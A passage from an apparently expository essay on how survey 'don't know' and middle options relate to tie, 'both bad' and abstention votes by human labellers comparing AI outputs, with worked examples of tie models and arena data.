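Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. Their 1956 answers matched their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well, whereas the 1958 match should have been better if they had been gradually changing their minds.

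Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. Suppose that 30 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and 70 toss a coin. At the second interview, 35 of the 70 will switch sides and 35 will repeat their first answer by luck. A researcher will see 65 consistent people, of whom only 30 have an opinion. If Converse was right, people who switched sides would also answer at random at the third interview, which he could test. This prediction held very closely for the question on power and housing, which he treated as a limiting case. Other questions fitted less well.

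*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reanalysis of the same interviews, rejects the idea that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes. It argues that a person's answers can vary over time without being random. Someone who mildly favours public housing may say yes one year and no the next, depending on what is in the news. Ghafouri and colleagues' distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences in AI preference data is a version of the same dispute.

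Other researchers asked about things nobody could have had an opinion on. University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) describes how the political scientist George Bishop, nearly 40 years earlier, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. One third gave a firm opinion, although Bishop had made the act up. He called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and attributed them to social pressure. But people usually assume that an interviewer is asking about something real, so some respondents may have guessed what the act did and answered on that basis. The other two-thirds gave no firm opinion, so most respondents could resist whatever pressure there was.

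In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested filters, in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent has an opinion or explicitly offers "no opinion" as an answer. A filter often moved about a fifth of the sample to "don't know". When they asked about real but very obscure laws, about 30 per cent of people gave an opinion without a filter and about 10 per cent with one. Those opinions weren't all random, because people took cues from the laws' names and from their general trust in government. Schuman and Presser called people who gave an opinion only when there was no filter "floaters". *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) notes that Schuman and Presser called their own understanding of floaters "rudimentary".

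### The advice to leave the option out

Presser also co-wrote *The impact of "no opinion" response options on data quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002), which persuaded many survey organisations not to offer "don't know". The paper analysed nine experiments in three household surveys, conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990.

People with less education chose the "don't know" option more often, as did people who put little effort into the survey. Respondents also chose it more often when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud, and on questions that came later in the survey.

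Some of this evidence is consistent with both satisficing and real ignorance. People with less education may know less about public policy, so both accounts predict that they will say "don't know" more often. Secrecy could make people either lazier or more honest about their ignorance, because nobody is watching. The effect of a question's position is harder to explain without satisficing, because people's knowledge of a tax doesn't decline during an interview.

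Krosnick and colleagues then measured the quality of the answers in two ways. They checked whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, and whether answers changed when the researchers altered a detail that ought to matter. For example, support for a public programme should fall if its price goes up. People who answer at random will do badly on both measures, so if the "don't know" option keeps them out, answers should be better in the half of the sample that was offered it.

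Leaving out the "don't know" option didn't make answers less consistent or less responsive, so Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it probably doesn't improve the data and may lose meaningful opinions. If so, survey organisations seem to have good reason to leave it out, since it shrinks the sample without improving the data.

### Eight policies, online

Elkjær and Wlezien, two political scientists, doubted that this advice still held for online surveys or for subjects people know little about. In late 2022 they recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, the marketplace that also supplied MultiPref's labellers. They asked respondents whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, and gave a random half the option to answer "don't know". They told all respondents beforehand that they could skip questions.

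Respondents were allowed to skip questions. Those who were not offered a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05 per cent), while those who were offered it skipped or said "don't know" 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15 per cent). Permission to skip a question evidently does not work as a way of saying "I don't know". One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and later got the same question without that option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

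The share who took the option ranged from about 6 per cent on the minimum wage to 20 per cent on capital gains tax and 38.5 per cent on the estate tax. People who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics took it about twice as often as those who correctly answered four or five.

Respondents who were offered "don't know" but gave an answer were also surer of it than respondents who weren't offered the option. The difference averaged 0.2 standard deviations, and was 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien regard this as evidence against satisficing, since someone who says "don't know" to save effort has no reason to be less sure than anyone else. That inference seems hasty, because people are probably more tempted to save effort when their opinion is weak. The option could therefore remove unsure people whether they choose it to save effort or because they don't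 know.

The balance of opinion is a better test. If people without an opinion answer at random when "don't know" isn't offered, results should then be closer to 50–50. The average shift towards 50–50 was 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only the question on Covid vaccine mandates had a statistically significant shift, of 3 points.

Some shifts were much larger among the least informed respondents, who made up 18 per cent of the sample. Without a "don't know" option, they split almost evenly on the estate tax, but with it only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Their balance of opinion also shifted significantly on abortion (7.2 points) and an infrastructure bill (5.6 points). On three of the eight questions, it didn't shift in the expected direction. The best-informed respondents' balance of opinion hardly changed on most questions.

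Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that, without a "don't know" option, 37 per cent of the people who would have chosen it answered at random and the rest had a real preference. A rough calculation reproduces this figure. Average support was 67.3 per cent without the option and about 1 point higher among those who gave an opinion with it. If 15 per cent of respondents had no opinion and answered at random, they would lower average support by 0.15 × (68.3 − 50), or 2.7 points. The actual difference was about 1 point, which is 37 per cent of 2.7.

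This assumes that people who say "don't know" to save effort have the same preferences, on average, as people who answer. It also depends on a shift that may be zero (p = 0.12). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.3 points, so the share who were guessing could be anywhere from none to about four in five. The difference between groups is more informative. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate the share at 73 per cent for the least informed and 4 per cent for the best informed.

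If the 37 per cent figure is roughly right, it also helps explain why Krosnick and colleagues found no loss of quality. If 15 per cent of a sample would take the "don't know" option and 37 per cent of those would guess, only about 5.5 per cent of all answers are guesses. If people with opinions repeat their answer 85 per cent of the time and guessers repeat theirs half the time, the guessers lower the overall rate to 83 per cent. A researcher would need about 5,000 people in each half of the sample to detect that difference reliably. An experiment could therefore find no overall loss of quality even if most of the least informed respondents were guessing.

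The calculation also accounts only for guesses that split evenly. If people without an opinion all take the same cue from the question, they move the result in one direction and may make it look more decisive. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest this as one reason why three of their questions didn't produce the predicted results.

In *How Explicit “I Don’t Know” Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim reports a much larger experiment from 2021, with more than 32,000 respondents in ten countries. More respondents chose the option when questions were more demanding, and most of all when they were factual. Ghassim concludes that the option causes some satisficing, but that its potential benefits grow as questions get harder. Elkjær and Wlezien similarly argue that offering it on familiar subjects mostly loses data, while omitting it on obscure ones can misrepresent what the least informed people think.

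When many people answer "don't know" to a survey question, those who do choose an answer are often unsure as well. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure” (2021)* covers 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in the average confidence of those who answered it. This finding applies to questions rather than individuals, and researchers can use it only if the survey gives people a real chance to decline.

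### When there is a right answer

Ghassim found that offering "don't know" on factual questions lowered the share of all respondents who answered correctly but raised the share who were correct among those who gave an answer. In the terms used for labellers, coverage fell and selective accuracy rose. Ghassim infers that the option discourages guessing and cheating, so the people who still answer are more likely to know the answer.

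However, the same pattern would appear if the option also hid some knowledge. Suppose that 100 people answer a question with four choices, and 60 of them know the answer. If the other 40 guess blindly, 10 will be right, for a total of 70. Now the researcher adds "don't know", and 32 of the 40 take it. The remaining 8 get 2 right, so 62 of the 100 people are correct, or 91 per cent of the 68 who answered. If the 40 could instead rule out two of the four choices, half of them would have guessed right. Adding "don't know" would then reduce the total from 80 to 64, and accuracy among those who answered would be 94 per cent. In both cases, fewer people are right overall, but a larger share of the answers are right. The researcher can tell the cases apart by asking the 32 for their best guess, since they would get 8 right in the first case and 16 in the second.

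The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that willingness to guess is partly a matter of personality. Two people may know equally little about the Supreme Court, but the bold one guesses and sometimes scores a point, while the cautious one says "don't know" and never does. A survey that offers a "don't know" option will then underestimate what the public knows and distort comparisons between groups that differ in boldness. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without that option, as in educational testing. His cautious respondent resembles the observer with a wide undecided zone.

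Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested whether "don't know" answers hide knowledge in 2011, using live interviews from two large American survey projects and randomly varying how easy it was to say "don't know". They found no evidence that discouraging those answers produced more right answers than lucky guessing would. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys (2007)* reports a more direct test, in which people who had said "don't know" were asked for their best guess. Their guesses were statistically no better than chance. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, which draws on both studies and two others, puts the share of people who know a fact but still mark "don't know" at roughly 3 per cent.

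Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence guesses did beat chance, and the difference probably comes from the task. They always had a real pressure on the finger to guess from, however faintly they felt it. Someone who has never heard who leads the Senate has no such information. A labeller who can't tell which answer about warfarin is right could be in either position. She may vaguely remember that blood thinners and painkillers don't mix, or she may have no idea and see only that one answer is longer.

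Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms and found an important exception. On two of them, a large academic election study and Google Surveys, they also found no hidden knowledge. But workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks, did say "don't know" to things they knew. Brown and Pope attribute this to the frequent attention checks and quality controls these workers face, which teach them to avoid mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing platforms whose users differ in many other ways. If it's right, a crowd worker's "don't know" may partly reflect how previous clients treated errors.

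A substantive answer can also misrepresent what someone believes. In two experiments by Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions.

### "Don't know" in the middle of the scale

Many survey questions use a scale with a middle option such as "neither agree nor disagree". People can truthfully choose it because they have weighed both sides and ended up in the centre, or because they have never thought about the subject. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people who had chosen the middle option which of these they meant.

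In April and May 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people across Britain and asked each of them one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. A printed card listed five answers. "Don't know" wasn't among them, but interviewers recorded it if people volunteered it.

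Between 12 and 30 per cent chose the middle answer, depending on the question. The interviewer then asked these people whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or didn't really have one. Only 13 to 25 per cent said their opinion was in the middle. Some chose neither explanation, and most of the reasons they gave in their own words also amounted to not knowing. Sturgis and colleagues call middle answers that mean "I don't know" "face-saving don't knows".

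People with more education were more likely to hide a "don't know" in this way. Among people without an opinion, those with a degree had roughly two to three times the odds of choosing the middle option rather than saying "don't know", compared with those with no qualifications. Interest in politics or science had a similar effect on two of the questions. This is the opposite of what satisficing predicts, since educated and interested people should find it easiest to work out an answer. Sturgis and colleagues suggest that such people feel they ought to have an opinion and are embarrassed to admit they don't.

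They considered another explanation, that people had simply followed instructions and picked the closest answer on the card. In October 2008 they repeated two of the questions with a new sample and printed "don't know" on half of the cards.

| Question and card | Chose the middle answer | Said "don't know" | Truly neutral after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, without "don't know" | 24.7% | 24.0% | 5.0% |
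| European Commission, with "don't know" | 23.9% | 31.2% | 6% |
| Modified food, without "don't know" | 27.6% | 21.8% | 7.7% |
| Modified food, with "don't know" | 25.0% | 22.2% | 7.7% |

Offering an explicit "don't know" option hardly affected how many people chose the middle answer. In the question about the European Commission, it drew people from the satisfied and dissatisfied answers instead. The follow-up question revealed far more hidden "don't knows" than the explicit option did.

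Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects, and they expect a smaller effect on familiar ones. Their sample wasn't random. The wording of the follow-up may also have exaggerated the result, because "I have an opinion which is right in the middle" is quite a strong claim, and someone with mild, mixed feelings about modified food might prefer to say they don't really have an opinion.

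The label on the middle option probably matters too. Schuman and Presser used middle options with a definite meaning, such as keeping the marijuana laws as they were, and these reduced volunteered "don't knows" by only about 2 points. Someone without an opinion can truthfully choose "neither agree nor disagree", but "keep the laws the same" is a position. Similarly, a labeller who can't tell which output is better can choose "neither is better" without making a claim, whereas choosing "both are equally good" asserts that they are equal. Sturgis and colleagues recommend testing other labels but didn't do so.

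A scale with no middle doesn't solve the problem, because people without an opinion can choose a mild answer. The Pew Research Center asked people in the United States and Australia how much confidence they had in foreign leaders, and in one version let them say they had never heard of the person. For Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, this option cut the share with "some" confidence by 14 points and the share with "not too much" by 17. The shares with "a lot" and "none at all" stayed about the same. On a six-step scale like the one Wang and colleagues used for AI outputs, many labellers who choose "slightly better" may therefore be unable to tell which output is better.

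### From respondents to labellers

Elkjær and Wlezien's finding about skipping is probably the easiest to apply to labelling, because their respondents were online workers from a marketplace that AI researchers also use. If an interface has a Skip button but no "cannot tell" button, a low skip rate doesn't necessarily mean that labellers know the answers. Trained, long-term contractors with written rules about when to skip may behave differently from people who read one sentence in a consent form.

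Tiredness should matter more in labelling than in surveys. Krosnick and colleagues' respondents used the "don't know" option more towards the end of a single interview, and a labeller may judge hundreds of pairs. A developer can check for this by showing the same pairs to some labellers early in a shift and to others late. If the late labellers abstain more often, the extra abstentions come from fatigue, since labellers' knowledge of a subject doesn't decline during a shift.

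It's less clear how often labellers would use a tie to save face. Unlike Sturgis and colleagues' respondents, a labeller usually has no interviewer in front of her. But she may have been hired for her knowledge and may expect a supervisor to review her work, which gives her more reason to hide her ignorance than a survey respondent at home has. The remedy should work in either case. After choosing a tie, the labeller can indicate whether the outputs are equal or she can't tell, which takes one more click.

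The findings on non-attitudes are harder to apply to labellers. Bishop's respondents had only the name of an act, while labellers have two complete texts and can nearly always form some view about which reads better. They will probably guess at random less often than Bishop's respondents did and rely more on cues such as length and tone. This makes their judgments look more like opinions but does not necessarily make them more accurate.

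Krosnick and colleagues' advice also rests on a value judgement specific to opinion research. A half-formed view about a tax is still that person's view, and a survey that leaves it out represents the public less well. The same reasoning applies when a labeller is choosing between two poems or two tones of voice, but not when a labeller has a half-formed view that ibuprofen is probably safe with warfarin, because the developer wants to know whether the combination is safe.

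Abstentions are also easier for a developer to replace than for a pollster, because a developer can send the pair to another labeller, whereas nobody else can supply a survey respondent's missing opinion. If labellers abstained on 15 per cent of attempts, the developer would need about 18 per cent more attempts to collect the same number of verdicts. The increase would be larger if most of the unanswered pairs were ones that few of the available labellers could judge.

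## Ties and "both bad" votes on AI outputs

Much of the evidence on undecided votes about AI outputs comes from arenas, which are voting sites like Chatbot Arena. Later arenas cover web search, images and code. Users often decline to name a winner, but they aren't asked why.

### What users can press, and how often they do

Chatbot Arena lets voters choose either model, "tie" or "both are bad", and later projects have mostly copied these options. Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, has separate buttons for a tie between good answers and a tie between bad ones. BigCodeArena, where users can run the programs they are comparing, has "Tie" and "Both Bad".

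None of these sites has an "I cannot judge" button, and such options are rare. Google's contractors once had one, as did Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, but both groups mostly assessed single outputs rather than pairs.

Anand and colleagues' speech comparisons separate some of the reasons for an undecided verdict. Raters first give an overall verdict, which the interface locks. They then compare the same two recordings on six qualities, such as clarity and liveliness, using the same four buttons. A rater who chose "Both Good" overall but then prefers A for clarity and B for liveliness was probably weighing different strengths against each other. A rater who chose "Both Good" overall and for all six qualities probably heard no difference that mattered. Neither pattern would identify a rater who couldn't judge, although this matters less when the speech is in the rater's own language.

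Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, analysed 5,098 Search Arena votes on single answers. Users chose model A 1,714 times, model B 1,761 times, and neither model in the remaining 32 per cent of votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much lower median tie rate of 11.4 per cent on Chatbot Arena, among pairs of models with at least 200 votes for one model or the other. The rate may be lower because Lee counted only "tie" votes, or because the models were further apart in quality.

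Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also checked whether tied answers resembled each other. They had GPT-4.1 list the facts a good answer should contain, about 12 or 13 per question, and score each answer by how many it covered. The answer users preferred tended to score higher. When users called both good, the difference in scores clustered around zero, so many of these ties probably reflect answers with similar content.

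The scores measure coverage better than truth. GPT-4.1 drew its list of facts partly from the two answers, and the results hardly changed when it drew the list from those answers alone. A fluent answer that wrongly says warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together could score well on such a list. The researchers also left "both bad" votes out of this comparison, so it can't show whether the answers in those pairs were also similar to each other.

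### Two formulas for ties

Two standard extensions of the Bradley–Terry formula, by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) and Roger Davidson (1970), add ties. Both are easier to write with strengths than with scores. If A has score a and B has score b, their strengths are x = e^a and y = e^b. The Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is then x / (x + y), so a competitor three times as strong as its opponent wins 75 per cent of the time.

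Rao and Kupper add a threshold, θ, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = x / (x + θy)

P(B wins) = y / (y + θx)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

In terms of scores, a labeller chooses an output only if it seems better than the other by more than log θ. Smaller differences fall in the undecided zone from perception experiments, with its boundaries at equal distances from zero. If θ is 1, the zone disappears and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

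Davidson instead treats the tie as a third competitor, whose strength is a weight ν times the geometric mean of the other two:

P(A wins) = x / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(B wins) = y / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(tie) = ν√(xy) / (x + y + ν√(xy))

When two outputs have equal strength, Rao and Kupper's formula with a threshold of 1.5 gives each a win probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and leaves 20 per cent for ties. Davidson's formula with a tie weight of 0.5 gives the same probabilities, with 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 40 per cent, for each output and 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 per cent, for ties.

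If A is three times as strong as B, Rao and Kupper's formula gives A a 3 / (3 + 1.5), or 67 per cent, probability of winning and B a 1 / (1 + 4.5), or 18 per cent, probability. The remaining 15 per cent is the probability of a tie. In Davidson's formula, the tie has a strength of half of √3, or 0.87. The total strength is 3 + 1 + 0.87, or 4.87, so the probability of a tie is 18 per cent.

| Formula and strengths | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's odds if ties are discarded | A's odds if each tie counts as half a win |
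|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, equal | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Rao–Kupper, 3 to 1 | 66.7% | 15.2% | 18.2% | 3.67 to 1 | 2.88 to 1 |
| Davidson, equal | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Davidson, 3 to 1 | 61.7% | 17.8% | 20.6% | 3 to 1 | 2.40 to 1 |

In both formulas, ties are most common between equals and become rarer as the gap between the two sides grows. They fall faster in Rao and Kupper's formula, which predicts 7 per cent ties at 10 to 1, compared with 13 per cent in Davidson's.

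The last two columns matter to anyone who fits ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to votes that include ties. If Davidson's formula is right, discarding the ties still recovers the true ratio of 3 to 1, while splitting them understates the gap. If Rao and Kupper's is right, discarding the ties exaggerates the gap, and splitting them comes close to the true ratio.

Neither formula has a term for the question or the voter. Each uses a single number, θ or ν, for every reason a voter might not name a winner, including ignorance.

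### Whether a draw means that two models are equal

Arena rankings have usually treated a draw as a sign that two models are equally good. The Elo system, which comes from chess, counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A 3-to-1 favourite has an expected result of 0.75, so a draw lowers its rating by 0.25K, where K scales every adjustment, and raises its opponent's by the same amount. A win raises the favourite's rating by 0.25K, which offsets one draw.

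Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this treatment in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They suspected that draws depend more on the question than on the models, since two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question correctly. They used three sets of arena votes: 106,000 on text answers from 55 models, 24,000 on search answers from 13 models, and 30,000 on answers about images from 17 models. In each set, 30 to 40 per cent of the votes were draws.

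The researchers went through the votes in each set in chronological order, predicting each vote from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings with the actual result. They tested four rating systems this way, once with all updates and once without updates for draws. Both versions had to predict draws, so skipping the draw updates did not make the test easier.

Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and dataset. The average relative gain was 3.0 per cent for Elo, 1.1 per cent for Bradley–Terry, 0.7 per cent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 per cent for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small. On the search data, for example, Bradley–Terry accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come merely from using fewer votes.

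To find what does predict a draw, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the questions from 3,000 of the text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions (difficulty 0) as on others, and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones (subjectivity 0). Intermediate ratings made no reliable difference, while the most subjective questions produced fewer draws.

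Draws were about equally common whatever the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the widest tenth of gaps, where the ratio fell to between 0.89 and 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly do not indicate equal ability.

Their finding about gaps is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most of the models in the text data were close in strength. The higher-rated model won only about 61 per cent of decisive votes. For a pair with that win rate, both tie formulas, with the settings used above, predict between 19 and 20 per cent draws, compared with 20 per cent for equally matched models, so the line would be nearly flat even if the formulas were exactly right.

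Lee found a clear relationship in data with wider gaps between models. Across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the tie rate correlated at −0.575 with the favourite's margin. Among pairs within 10 percentage points of an even split, the median tie rate was 21.1 per cent, nearly double the overall figure. In Lee's main analysis, the favourite in the median pair took 82 per cent of decisive votes. At that gap, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts 14 per cent ties and Davidson's predicts 16. The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest, though the comparison is rough because the margins in Lee's analysis of ties differ somewhat from those in the main analysis.

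The improvement from ignoring draws is better evidence, though mainly against counting a draw as half a win. We would expect this improvement under Davidson's formula, because decisive votes alone recover the right odds. TrueSkill, which already has its own threshold for draws, improved least. However, Glicko-2 counts a draw as half a win and improved only slightly more, so the treatment of draws can't be the only reason the systems differ.

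A tie vote can also be correct but provide little information about the models. If both models name the right capital of France, a user who votes "tie" has judged well. Tang and colleagues' results are therefore no reason to distrust labellers who vote "tie" on easy questions.

Tang and colleagues' results are less informative about labellers who don't know which answer is better. GPT-4.1 rated how hard each question was, which can differ greatly from how hard the answers are to judge. Whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is an easy question for a good model, but many users couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Tang and colleagues also don't report checking GPT-4.1's ratings against people's.

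Tang and colleagues probably counted "both are bad" votes as draws. They describe every vote as a win, a loss or a draw and never mention "both are bad", although the arenas offer it. In Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' smaller release of the search data, 32 per cent of votes were either draws or "both are bad", which fits the 30 to 40 per cent that Tang and colleagues report.

Counting ties and "both bad" votes together as draws could hide a relationship with question difficulty. As questions get harder, we would expect fewer ties between two good answers and more "both bad" votes. These trends would partly offset each other, which could explain why Tang and colleagues found draws about equally common on moderate and very hard questions. Counting the two kinds of vote separately would test this.

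### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some items have no single right verdict, however much the labeller knows. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this "rating indeterminacy". For example, an answer's helpfulness may depend on how much detail the reader wants, and a remark's toxicity may depend on who says it to whom. A labeller may consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but most tasks allow only one answer.

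An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compares this kind of forced choice with letting labellers mark every answer they find reasonable. The results can differ greatly. Suppose 40 of 100 labellers think a comment is clearly toxic, and the other 60 think either answer is defensible but pick "no" when they have to choose. Forced choice gives 40 per cent "yes", just as it would if those 60 were certain the comment was harmless. If the labellers could mark both answers, all 100 would mark "yes" in the first case and only 40 in the second.

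Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover the full sets of reasonable answers from forced choices unless each possible set has its own response option. Adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no question meets this condition, provided that labellers choose it whenever they think both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one verdict per item with such an option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three without it. But the simulated labellers always used the option as instructed, whereas Sturgis and colleagues found in a survey that real people also choose middle options to avoid admitting that they don't know.

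The information lost by forcing a choice matters when a developer wants an AI judge to replace human labellers. The usual test measures how often the judge matches people's forced choices, but on an ambiguous item the judge may choose differently from people even though it would rate the same answers as reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual test could select a judge that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one their own method selected.

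Civil Comments is a public set of online comments that people rated for toxicity. Its published data combine "hard to say" with a real verdict, "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues could recover "very toxic" and "toxic" as separate answers, but they had to assume how many people in the combined category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer.

They tried values from 0 to 40 per cent and measured how often each of five AI judges agreed with the human group on whether to remove a comment. Up to 20 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge. At 30 per cent, Mistral Small matched the human decisions 84 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 55 per cent. At 40 per cent, the figures were 100 and 42. Both models are long out of date, but the choice of best judge depended on an assumption about people whose answers the dataset had merged. More data in the same format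 could not have shown which assumption was right.

The researchers in this example modelled the sets of reasonable answers instead of collecting them from people, so the example doesn't show how labellers would use such a format. In a pairwise comparison, the format could at least separate ties from differences that are hard to weigh. A labeller comparing two poems could mark both "A is better" and "B is better" as defensible without claiming that the poems are equally good.

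Letting labellers mark more than one verdict would work less well for recording ignorance. A labeller who cannot tell which answer about warfarin is right might mark every verdict, because for all she knows any of them could be correct. A critic who understands two poems and finds the choice between them open would give the same response, although the warfarin question has only one right answer. The labeller would still need a separate way to record that she cannot judge.

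### Discarding, splitting or modelling ties

Developers can discard ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or fit a statistical model that gives ties their own probability. According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena recorded a tie as both a win and a loss in its online Bradley–Terry ratings, which pulls the two ratings together.

Lee discards ties in order to work out how many votes an evaluation needs. If the better model wins a share of 0.5 + δ of decisive votes, then for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluation needs about

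n = 2.63 / δ²

A model that wins 56 per cent of decisive votes has a δ of 0.06, so the evaluation needs about 731 decisive votes. If 35 per cent of votes name no winner, it has to collect about 1,125 votes in total. For the median well-sampled pair on Chatbot Arena, with a δ of 0.321, 26 decisive votes are enough. Ties therefore add the most to the number of votes needed when models are close, which is also where Lee found the most ties.

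Votes can still split almost evenly when people are able to test the outputs. On BigCodeArena, 41 per cent of model pairs were within 10 points of an even split, compared with 17.6 per cent of well-sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, and small samples produce more extreme splits as well as some misleadingly close ones. Lee warns that an evaluation that finds no winner has often collected too few votes, and that such a result doesn't show the models are equal.

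Lee also tried other ways of handling ties. At the 10th percentile, where models are close, the margin was 0.133 with ties discarded, 0.105 with ties split, and 0.093 with every tie counted against one of the models. Lee puts the number of votes needed at 186, 300 and 385, respectively. These are about a quarter higher than the formula above gives, but they rise in the same proportion.

Discarding ties or splitting them makes little difference to the number of votes needed to decide which of two models is ahead. The figures of 186 votes for discarding and 300 for splitting are not directly comparable, because the 186 are all decisive and the 300 include ties. The fall in the margin from 0.133 to 0.105 implies that about 21 per cent of votes were ties, so collecting 186 decisive votes would take about 235 votes in total. The figure of 300 is also too high, because the formula assumes that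 every vote is a full win or loss. Half-wins vary less, which makes a given margin easier to detect, and correcting for this lowers the figure for splitting to about 235 as well.

It makes more difference to the estimated size of the lead, which is what a reward model learns. Suppose again that 60 of 100 labellers mark a tie between the warfarin answers, 29 prefer the fluent wrong answer B and 11 prefer the correct answer A. Fitted to these votes alone, the four treatments give B the following leads:

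| Treatment of the 60 ties | B's lead in score | Chance that B beats A, leaving ties aside |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0.97 | 72.5% |
| Count each as half a win for both | 0.36 | 59% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.60 | 72.5% |
| Davidson | 0.97 | 72.5% |

None of the treatments puts the correct answer first. Discarding the ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did, counts only the 40 labellers who chose an answer, and most of them were wrong. Splitting the ties reduces B's lead, but only because it treats the 60 undecided labellers as if they had found the answers equally good. Splitting would also reduce a correct answer's lead if many labellers were undecided.

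A reward model might well benefit from training on ties between outputs that are equally good. If labellers mark a tie when two correct answers differ only in length, those votes could teach the model to stop rewarding length, and discarding them loses that information. But when a labeller marks a tie between a right and a wrong answer because she cannot tell which is better, training on that vote teaches the model to give them similar scores. Rao and Kupper's formula and Davidson's can't prevent this, because both treat every tie as a sign that the outputs are close in quality.

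Recording "both good" and "both bad" separately doesn't guarantee that researchers will analyse them sensibly. Anand and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict a rater's overall preference from her verdicts on the six qualities. They coded "both good" as a win for system A and "both bad" as a loss, although neither verdict favours A over B. The model predicted preferences with 86.1 per cent accuracy in five languages it had not seen in training, but that accuracy doesn't show that the coding captured what raters meant when they named no winner.

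### What arena votes cannot show about ignorance

If 30 per cent of the votes on a site are ties or "both bad", users may have judged competently and found all of those pairs equal. Alternatively, only half of those pairs may have been equal, and users may not have known enough to choose in the other half. The recorded votes would be identical in both cases, and collecting more votes with the same buttons would not distinguish them.

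Arena data also lacks the repetition that might allow an indirect answer. If several people had judged the same two answers, an analyst could see whether one person called a tie where others agreed on a winner. But Lee found that, among well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, more than 99.9 per cent of prompts appeared only once for a given pair. Users in Chatbot Arena's early data also cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is usually too few to show whether a given person calls ties unusually often.

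Chiang and colleagues let users who couldn't choose after the first answers continue the conversation until they identified a winner. Some of these users may vote for the model that does better on an easier follow-up question, so their inability to judge the first answers is recorded as a preference. Others may close the page without voting, which leaves their inability to judge out of the data.

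Differences in tie rates between groups are just as ambiguous. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that ties were least common on German questions, and suggest that the models differed more in their ability to handle German. Another possibility is that German-speaking users knew more about the subjects they asked about, or were more willing to name a winner. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need questions with known answers and a way for users to record that they couldn't judge.

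## How pay, penalties and professional norms change who abstains

In the 2010s, computer scientists tested an "unsure" button in labelling tasks whose right answers they already knew. The questions were simple, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a wolf, and none involved comparing AI outputs. But unlike arena votes, these experiments recorded both whether people were right and when they declined to answer. The researchers also had to account for pay, because a labeller who is paid only for answers loses income when she admits that she can't tell.

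### Five people and a thousand tweets

Zhong, Tang and Zhou, in *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option*, asked five people from their university to sort 1,000 tweets into four topics: jobs, music, Prince William's wedding and the killing of Osama bin Laden. They took the right answers from the tweets' hashtags. Each person could also say they were unsure.

| Person | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Selective accuracy |
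|---|---|---|---|---|
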